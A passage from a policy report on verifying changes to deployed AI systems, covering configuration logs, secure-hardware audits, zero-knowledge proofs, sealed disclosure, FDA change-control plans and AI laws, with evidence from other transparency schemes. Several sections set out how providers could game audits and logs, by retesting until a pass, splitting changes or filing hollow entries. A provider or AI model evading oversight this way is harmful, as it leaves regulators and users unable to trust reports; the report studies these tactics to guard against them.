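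Contracts can also prevent outsiders from repeating a test. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and five other providers restrict competing uses in terms that might cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and news reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns.

One researcher assigned all the scores, and the other checked them against the cited evidence. A low score means outsiders can't see the evidence, not that the company tests badly.

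*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly found that none of the seven developers and six hosts it covered had public documents that fully linked an evaluation to the model customers were getting. A full link required the documents to identify the version evaluated, show customers which version they were getting, and explain when a change would lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one's scope.

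The paper also describes four small experiments on live systems. One examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, the addresses customers send requests to. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the last repeated the same questions for 30 days with randomness turned off. Behaviour could vary in all four respects, but the experiments could not identify the causes because nothing tied the live systems to a particular evaluated version. A configuration log with bound results would at least have narrowed the possible causes.

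### Running the test in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for an auditor to test a secret model with secret questions and prove the result to the public. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A secure machine starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The provider and the auditor check the attestation before they send anything.
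3. The provider sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The machine decrypts both in protected memory, runs the test in isolation and produces a single overall result.
5. The machine hashes the model and the test, and signs a statement that ties both hashes to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When somebody later uses the model, a secure machine checks its hash against the logged one and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

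Anyone who builds this should check that the signature covers the result. The paper's text says it does, but its pseudocode signs only the two hashes. For entry B, the machine would also have to hash the whole manifest, because the threshold isn't part of the model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 500 questions per test. The secure Amazon machines they used had no GPUs and little memory, so they stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision.

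| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model, secure machine | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| 4-bit model, ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| 16-bit model, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper says that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by the paper's own prices it costs about 48 times as much. An ordinary processor already cost about 22 times as much as a GPU, and the secure machine roughly doubled that.

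A test of 12,000 requests averaging 300 tokens would cost about $209 at the prototype's rate and $4 on the GPU. Few companies would mind paying $209, but the test would keep one secure machine busy for 23 days, compared with five hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times. Large commercial models are harder to test because they need several GPUs working together, which secure GPUs did not support at the time.

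The lower accuracy probably comes mostly from the reduced precision rather than the secure hardware, since the 4-bit model did about as well on an ordinary processor. The design allows a provider to test the compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. The score would then be genuine but describe a slightly different model from the one being served. The 7.5-point gap is larger than many regressions a log reader would want to detect, so a strict binding should require the provider to test the version it serves.

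### Certifying source code without publishing it

Entry C poses a different problem because the provider may be unwilling to show anyone the source code of its serving build. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) proposes a way for the provider to prove facts about the code while keeping it private.

The provider runs two programs on its source code, both on secure hardware. A builder compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the hash of the source to the hash of the build. An auditor program examines the same source, for example by scanning it for security flaws, and signs a certificate linking that source's hash to the findings. The provider then deploys the build.

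A verifier asks the live server to attest to the hash of its running software and checks it against the builder's certificate. The verifier also checks that the builder's and auditor's certificates give the same hashes for the source code and build settings. If everything matches, the running software came from the source code that produced the auditor's findings. The verifier never sees the code, and the build doesn't have to be reproducible. The builder and auditor programs must be open to inspection, because otherwise the provider could write ones that approve anything.

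The findings can be anything a program can work out. For entry C, an auditor program could compare the old and new source code and certify that the edit changed only the text of diagnostic messages. Imamura does not describe this check, but it would show whether the provider had corrected a spelling mistake or rewritten the sampling routine. It would not catch a compiler fault, such as the one in Claude's servers in 2025.

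Most of this idea has not been built yet. Imamura's prototype scans a Python script with Bandit, a free security tool, and signs the findings, but it does not include the builder or the check on a live server. The certificates also leave out any libraries that the server loads separately when it runs.

### Secure hardware or mathematical proof

Both designs depend on the chip maker and on the secrecy of the keys inside its chips. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access to a machine extracted its signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with those keys can forge attestations. A provider that runs its own data centre has physical access and may also have a reason to cheat, so Imamura recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, host the builder and the auditor program. Under this recommendation, Google would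 have to use a competitor's data centre.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each verifier can choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data it used. A provider could use one to prove that the model with a given hash got a given score on a given test. The verifier doesn't need to trust any hardware, but does have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. Some of the more efficient methods also require several parties to carry out an initial set-up honestly.

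The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that speed, generating one proof for each of 12,000 requests would take 54 days. Bicakci considers the method impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. According to Imamura, proving that a compiler or a security scan ran correctly would be even harder, because more complex computations take more work to prove. Secure hardware, by contrast, slows the computation by only a roughly constant factor.

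Safety classifiers may be a more realistic place to start, since they can be much smaller than the models they protect. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds per proof for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with 16 tokens. For a classifier of that size, 12,000 proofs would take one machine about two weeks, or 15 machines about a day, and longer requests would take more time.

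Other proofs need less computation but keep less secret. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes about 6 milliseconds to commit the provider to every step of a calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the model. A verifier can check that path in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights on the path, so each proof reveals a small part of the model.

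### Sealed disclosure

If evidence is too sensitive to publish, such as miss rates for each type of attack, the provider can publish a hash of the document and show the document to an auditor later. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a matching hash shows the document existed in that form by the date of the entry, so the provider couldn't have rewritten its test results after an accident.

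A plain hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. If the provider sealed entry B's new threshold this way, anyone could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. The provider can prevent this by hashing the content together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret until it opens the seal.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses salts in a scheme for committing to many files at once. Random numbers from a public source later determine which files the provider must open. Suppose a provider has committed to 500 test reports, 10 of which are blank, and each report has a 10 per cent chance of selection. The auditor has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one blank report. The provider can choose to open extra files, but it must label them so that nobody mistakes hand-picked reports for random ones.

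Anthropic already uses sealed disclosure for software vulnerabilities that its models find. It publishes hashes of the findings in a ledger, then publishes the details after the disclosure window closes.

A seal is only useful if somebody can make the provider open it. A provider could falsely claim to have lost the file or the salt, so the rules should treat any seal it fails to open as missing evidence. It could also seal two contradictory reports and later open the more convenient one, so the auditor should ask for every sealed document connected with an entry.

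### Genuine results that still mislead

A score can be perfectly bound and still come from a poor test. Tech Policy Press' *the model you audit is not the model you ship* describes compressed models that looked harmless on the tests normally used for certification. When the same models were asked open questions in eight languages, about a quarter of their answers contained unprompted stereotypes, as judged by another model. A provider could truthfully attest to the certification scores of such models.

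The provider can also run a good test several times and publish only the best result. Imamura acknowledges that a developer could do this with certificates, each of which would be valid. In the earlier example of a test that flags 80 per cent of harmful changes, a single pass lowered the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. If the provider could try up to five times, with fresh questions each time, about 67 per cent of harmful changes would pass at least once, as would almost all harmless ones. A published pass would then lower the chance of harm only to 1.4 per cent.

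The remedy is for the provider to commit to its tests before running them. It logs the hash of the configuration and a list of the tests, with the number of questions and runs, the thresholds for failure and a date for the results. It must then publish the result of every listed test, and readers can see if one is missing. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) applies the idea to privacy audits of shared document-search systems. The operator publishes hashes of its privacy limits and of a random seed before the audit period begins, so it can't pick more convenient random numbers afterwards.

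The provider should also commit to the configuration before it sees the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification process in which the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train the model on that data. The design by Schnabl and colleagues helps because the provider never sees the test.

A provider that has to commit to tests beforehand can still run many tests on its own machines first, where no log records them, and then commit to the ones it expects to pass. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that the people who rely on the certificates specify which audits they require. If the auditor also keeps the questions secret, the provider can practise only on similar ones.

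A provider that fails can also make a trivial edit to the configuration, which changes its hash, and try again until it passes by luck. Numbering the attempts would expose this. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, each commitment can carry a sequence number, so a missing attempt would leave a gap, and readers could see that a pass came after, say, four failures.

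A list written in advance also covers only the problems that the provider plans to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI did not plan to test for sycophancy. Providers should be free to add unplanned results, as long as they label them as such.

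## Deciding which changes need which evidence

A provider that changes its system several times a week can't run a full evaluation each time, but if it tests nothing, readers see only hashes. It could instead run a quick test on every change and a full evaluation on those the test flags. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 changes, 200 of them harmful, the test flags 650. If a full evaluation takes 50 times the resources of the quick test, this approach takes about a twelfth of the resources needed to fully evaluate every change.

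The quick test would still pass 40 harmful changes. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a clumsy answer, but not if the worst outcome is help with a pathogen. A rule therefore has to determine how each change is treated before the provider knows how that change turned out.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

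| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous capability that the system did not have before | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
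| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, document search, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

A provider always knows when it has edited a component, but it must take measurements to discover a capability shift or drift. The component trigger would therefore have to come first, and the logged disclosure would need at least a quick test to show whether the capability or drift trigger also applies.

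Entries A and B clearly fall under the component trigger. Entry C is less certain because the list doesn't mention the serving software. Two of the three faults in Claude's servers in 2025 arose in that software.

Entry B also shows why the evaluation a change triggers should depend on which layer changed. A regulator could well call the doubled miss rate in the invented test a significant change in refusals. The provider would then have to run a full evaluation, including tests of what the main model can do, even though the main model has not changed. Repeating only the tests that the change could affect would take less work and give readers just as much information.

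Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They expect regulators and companies to negotiate over which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also expect providers to resist firm thresholds, which would raise costs, expose companies to more audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates allow.

A provider can also game any fixed threshold. It can tune its system to the reference prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. A provider could also split one large change into several small ones that each stay under the limit, which is another reason to measure from a fixed baseline.

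Outsiders can't check for any of this if their contracts forbid benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for people who test these systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical-device regulators already use a version of such a scheme. In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This slows improvements to AI software, so in 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to seek approval for planned changes in advance, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

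The manufacturer does this by including a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts. A description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what result each test must reach. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests control the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted.

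If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying to the FDA again. If the change fails a test, or the manufacturer departs from the protocol, the manufacturer probably needs a new application. Selling the altered device without one would generally break the law, and the FDA could have the device seized. Amending the plan usually requires an application too, so a manufacturer can't quietly relax a limit after seeing a bad result.

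The rules also limit gradual decline. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under that plan. A newer version can become the baseline only after the FDA has reviewed it.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In November 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to give Fibresolve a new model architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function.

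The public summary released by the FDA (2025) gives the reason, test method, and possible benefits and risks for each kind of change. The new version must perform at least as well as the old version in a statistical comparison like the one used for the original device. But the summary contains no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether an update that missed 1 per cent more patients would fail, or one that missed 10 per cent more would pass.

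The number became public in July 2026, when *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reported on an update that added the extra inputs. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the protocol allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author of the paper.

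| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed easily because both intervals lie well above −10. Both intervals also include zero, so the update may not be better than the old version.

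Ten points is a generous allowance for software that finds only 41 per cent of cases. With a similar spread of results, an update that missed four more of the 83 patients would probably have passed. Imvaria based the limit on the lower end of the confidence interval for the old version's performance, which was about 31 per cent on these patients. A smaller original study would have given a wider interval and so a looser limit, which means this method rewards providers for testing less. A verifier should therefore ask how much loss users could accept, as well as how the limit was calculated.

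The public documents also differ on when the company made its commitment. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of the device's original authorisation, while the FDA's summary describes it as an addition to the original device. An append-only log of the plan would have shown which is correct.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public documents covered all four of the elements Dabek and colleagues looked for in 72 per cent of those plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices from 2024.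 Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using them.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and its maker could check the answers against confirmed diagnoses, whereas a chatbot has no single task and often no single right answer. AI devices on the market generally stay locked between controlled updates, as *AEGIS* points out, while a chatbot's provider may edit several layers in a week. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this limitation about a similar scheme proposed for medical devices in the EU.

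The safety classifier is the part of a chatbot that most resembles Fibresolve, because it sorts requests into two groups and people can label a test set in advance. A provider could log a plan for it once:

"We may set the threshold anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. Before each change, we will test the new threshold on at least 2,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. The miss rate may rise above the January baseline by no more than 3 percentage points overall and 5 in any topic or language."

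Later entries could then be short, since each would only need to cite the plan and report the results. Without a regulator, nobody would check whether the limits were sensible before the provider started using them, but readers could at least see the limits and object.

Such a plan needs an exception for emergencies. A provider that learns of a new way around its safeguards may have to tighten a threshold within the hour. It could log the change at once, mark it as untested and promise test results by a stated date.

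### What the law asks when a system changes

The EU's AI Act has its own version of the predetermined plan. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

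The definition contains no measure of behaviour, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail an advance description needs. A provider might write "thresholds may change to improve performance" and treat every later adjustment as planned. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

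These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For other high-risk systems, they start in 2028.

A general chatbot is not usually high-risk by itself, but a company can build a high-risk product on top of one, such as a hiring tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company selling the tool is responsible for the whole tool's compliance and depends on the model's provider for technical information. If that provider raised a threshold, as in entry B, the company would have to judge whether its own product had undergone a substantial modification, and the log entry alone would hardly help it decide.

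General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a company must update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Changes that can undermine the case include further training, access to new tools and more computing power at run time. If the company is making the change deliberately, it should finish updating the report before releasing the change.

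The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". For entry B, much would depend on what the provider had told the AI Office. If the provider's case relied on a filter that stopped 95 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, a fall to 86 per cent would be hard to dismiss as immaterial.

The European Commission's guidelines set a numerical cutoff for one kind of modification, measured in computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this cutoff mainly concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Editing a prompt, moving a threshold or changing a routing rule involves no training, so none of these changes would reach the cutoff.

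California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A verifier should start with the framework because the law also requires large developers to follow it. The reporting duty applies to models, so a provider could argue that a new threshold on a separate classifier does not modify the frontier model.

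New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Like the California law, they rely largely on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. An incident report is written after harm occurs, not when a configuration is edited, so it may come months after the log entry that would help explain the harm. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which could give an outsider a regular occasion to open sealed evidence.

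### Minimum fields for each kind of change

The table below is a synthesis of the evidence in the preceding sections, not a standard that any regulator has adopted. It assumes that every entry already gives:

- when the change went live, and which products and what share of users it reached
- hashes of the whole configuration before and after
- a rationale with a prediction that could turn out wrong
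- the tests the provider committed to in advance, their results, and the smallest change they could have detected

| Change | Also public | Sealed for an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Old and new text, or a description of each edit if the text is secret; answers to the same questions with and without the edited lines | The assembled prompt, including tool descriptions; any secret text |
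| Threshold | Which direction is stricter; what happens to blocked requests; the classifier's version and purpose; miss and false-positive rates before and after | Exact values, if secret; rates by topic and language; the distribution of scores |
| Retrained classifier | Whether the definition of harm changed; both error rates for both versions, using one definition throughout | The old and new rules; test requests; miss rates for each attack technique |
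| Serving build | Which part of the software changed; how often the builds disagree, and how often the old build disagrees with itself; the hardware tested | The source code changes, or a certificate describing them; compiler settings; results by hardware and batch size |
| Routing | Which kinds of request now go elsewhere, and what share of traffic they make up; how both models score on those requests | The exact rule; results for each kind of request |
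| Default setting | Old and new values; who is affected; the effect on quality and speed; how to change it back | Results by task; the usage data behind the decision |

New weights can affect any behaviour, so they need a full evaluation and are left out of the table. For the other changes, the amount of testing should depend on the worst plausible result. A corrected spelling mistake in the serving software needs only a check that the old and new builds give identical answers in repeatable mode. A new line about pharmacists needs a few hundred paired questions, including some on whether the assistant still gives the right dose. A looser threshold on a classifier that screens for help with weapons needs the full test, however small the change.

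The public entry should also include a salted hash of each sealed document.

### Entry B, completed

With these fields filled in, the hypothetical provider's second entry might look like the example below. All details are invented. Because the log is append-only, the provider adds the results in a linked entry three days after the change.

| Field | Entry B |
|---|---|
| Change | Refusal threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.65. The classifier blocks requests that score at or above the threshold, so it now blocks fewer. |
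| Classifier | Version 3.2, unchanged. It scores users' requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harm. |
| When a request is blocked | The user sees a notice and gets no answer. |
| Reach | All users of the app and the API, in all languages, from 09:00 UTC on 14 April |
| Whole configuration | Hash before: 41d0…c7e2. Hash after: 9be6…05fa. |
| Reason | The classifier wrongly blocks 2.0% of harmless requests, many of them about health. |
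| Prediction, logged 10 April | Wrongful blocks will fall to 1.0% or less. At least half of the harmless requests released will be about health. Misses will rise by no more than 3 points overall and 5 in any topic or language. |
| If a limit on misses is exceeded | Restore the old threshold within a week. |
| Test, logged 10 April | 2,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, scored once, with both thresholds applied to the same scores. Results due 17 April. |
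| Wrongful blocks | Down from 2.0% to 0.5% (a fall of 1.3 to 1.7 points). Prediction met. |
| Health questions | 93 of the 150 harmless requests released, or 62% (54% to 70%). Prediction met. |
| Misses overall | Up from 5.0% to 10.0% (a rise of 4.0 to 6.0 points). Limit exceeded. |
| Misses by topic and language | Limit exceeded in one topic and one language. Details sealed. |
| Smallest rise in misses the test would probably have detected | 0.4 points |
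| Change since the 5 January baseline | Misses up 5.4 points |
| What users will notice | The assistant answers many health questions that it used to refuse. The filter also lets through twice as many harmful requests. |
| Sealed, with salted hashes published | Miss rates by topic and language, the test requests, all scores, and the record of who approved the change |
| Follow-up | Entry of 20 April restores the threshold to 0.50. |

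A hospital that reads this learns that its staff will get more answers to health questions for six days, after which refusals will return to their old rate. An auditor can open the sealed results and find that the topic was cyberattacks and the language was Swahili.

The entry also shows that the provider made a mistake by not testing the new threshold before deploying it. Moving a threshold requires no retraining, so the provider could have applied both values to the same scores on 10 April and seen the failure before it affected any user. Under an FDA-style plan, the provider would have run this test first and kept the threshold at 0.50.

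## Recognising a log that complies but informs nobody

A provider could fill in every field of the completed entry B and still tell readers almost nothing. The same change might look like this in the log of a provider that wants to satisfy a rule and reveal as little as possible:

| Field | Entry B, hollow version |
|---|---|
| Change | Safety configuration updated |
| Configuration | Hash before: 41d0…c7e2. Hash after: 9be6…05fa. |
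| Reason | To improve helpfulness and safety |
| Prediction | User experience will improve |
| Test | Standard evaluation suite, passed |
| What users will notice | Most users will notice no difference |
| Sealed | Full results, with a salted hash published |

Every line could be true, and the entry would comply with a rule that required only these seven fields. But nobody could learn from it that twice as many harmful requests now get through.

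A hollow entry contains hashes without content, stock phrases and a test that the provider expected to pass. Other problems are visible only in the whole log. A provider can hide a threshold change among hundreds of spelling corrections. It can also split the change into 15 entries that each raise the threshold by 0.01, so that none triggers a rule requiring tests for moves of 0.05 or more. Sealed results also inform nobody if the only people allowed to open them never have time to do so.

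This can happen without bad intentions. An engineer who has to fill in the same form 40 times a week will soon start pasting in last week's answers.

No AI provider appears to run a full configuration log, so evidence on how such logs fail has to come from other schemes that make companies' decisions or software public. Researchers have measured several of these schemes.

### Default values and missing entries

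The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a record to a public database whenever they remove or restrict something a user has posted. Each record gives the grounds for the decision, the type of content and whether software made the decision.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted 1.49 billion records in the database's first 100 days, 67.8 per cent of them from Google Shopping. Readers can filter those out because each record names its platform. Finer filtering works only if platforms fill in the other fields properly, and often they didn't. None of the eight largest social media platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. YouTube added a keyword to about 83 per cent of its records, but it was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own categories to the official list.

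X marked every decision as made without automation. Its own transparency report for a partly overlapping period listed 74.3 per cent of actions against accounts as automated. X also classified 99.8 per cent of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for material such as AI-generated images.

The form caused some of the trouble. It had no option for decisions about accounts rather than posts, so Facebook and Instagram entered more than half of their cases as "other" and typed in that they concerned accounts. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, also concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. A configuration log would have the same problem if its form listed prompts and classifiers but not routing.

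In July 2025 the European Commission standardised the platforms' transparency reports and adjusted the database to match, which made it practical to compare the two by computer. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes that comparison for the second half of the year, when the eight platforms sent 630 million records. The table shows how many times some of the platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their rules.

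| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, everything else | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
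| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two columns should roughly agree. YouTube's figures for advertisements do, but for everything else its report lists about 175 times as many actions as the database. The report can also be the less complete record. For actions that followed a notice from a user, Snapchat sent the database 1,755,538 records but put only 2,961 in its report.

Trujillo and colleagues stress that a mismatch between the two records does not show what caused it. The platforms may have made mistakes, counted differently or interpreted the rules differently. The comparison also cannot detect actions missing from both records.

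Punctuality was a poor guide to quality. LinkedIn sent records every day with almost no delay, yet it routinely gave the content type as "other". X sent nothing on 52 days, and half of its records arrived more than 30 days after the decision. If a configuration log had the same delay, a hospital could use a changed assistant for a month before learning of the change.

### Audits that seldom fail

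New York City's law on hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit and makes employers post a summary of it on their websites. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to half an hour on each employer and often gave up without finding anything. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that an employer used such a tool.

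Those low numbers don't show that employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may believe the law doesn't apply, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

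A week with no entries in a configuration log would be just as ambiguous. The provider may have changed nothing, or it may have decided that its changes were too small to log. It could remove the doubt by signing a weekly statement that no layer had changed except as logged, since an auditor could disprove that statement if it were false.

The published audits looked good. They divided the rate at which a tool selected applicants from each group by the rate for the group it selected most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the study fell below it. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors mentioned clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may have been rational, because the city could fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below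 0.8 might help somebody win a much larger discrimination case.

A bigger collection gives a more mixed picture. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. Bad results did get published, but many of the audits were weak evidence either way. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would produce similar results for a fair tool and a biased one. In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

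One auditing firm announced that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm reported a failure.

Official supervision was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department also had a workbook for checking compliance but didn't use it. It has agreed to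 most of the recommended changes.

The 17 potential problems show that even these flawed documents were useful to a careful reader. A regulator that receives configuration logs will similarly need staff who know what to look for.

### Code without its settings

X has published much of the code that decides which posts its users see, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined what outsiders can learn from it. The release has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished list of posts a user sees and worked backwards, following each decision to the code and data behind it. They also checked whether the current system ever reaches each piece of code, then sorted the components into four classes.

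| Class | What an outsider can determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | What the component does, including its settings | A filter that removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | A reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, set to 0.75 in the code but adjustable on X's servers |
| III. Interface only | That a decision happens and what it produces, but not how | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
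| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

The most important components were in the classes that were harder to inspect. An external model predicts how likely the viewer is to like, reply to or share a post, and the system combines those predictions using 30 weights. All 30 are 0.0 in the published code, so the code doesn't show which kinds of engagement X rewards. Entry B, by contrast, gives the exact value of a setting but no information about the classifier that uses it.

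Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current system no longer reaches. They would have reported those as gaps too if they hadn't checked which code runs. A configuration log should therefore record when the provider retires a component, or readers may spend their time on settings that no longer affect anyone.

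Names can mislead as well. The release doesn't define "spam", "low quality" or "slop", although Grok applies all three labels. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing what such labels mean, citing files from Meta's AI agent Muse that somebody had posted online. The agent's "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. A log entry that reads only "safety list updated" could hide a similarly unexpected change.

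The published code also did not reliably show what X was running on any particular day. In 2023 Elon Musk said that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but after its first release the repository received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. The audit does not cover the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

Even so, the release "shows where to look", in the researchers' words, because they can now ask X for specific missing items. They want the live values of the settings, Grok's instructions and error rates, a list of the code that actually runs, and new releases whenever the live system changes.

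### Monitors that miss entries

The public logs of website certificates have clearer entries and more experienced readers than any of these schemes. Monitors do most of the checking. These services search the logs and alert the owners of web addresses to suspicious certificates, so the system depends on their searches being complete. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) did the first systematic study of monitors, using 88 logs, five monitoring services and about 3 million certificates. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, warns that monitors cannot guarantee complete results, so a fraudulent certificate may sit in a log unnoticed.

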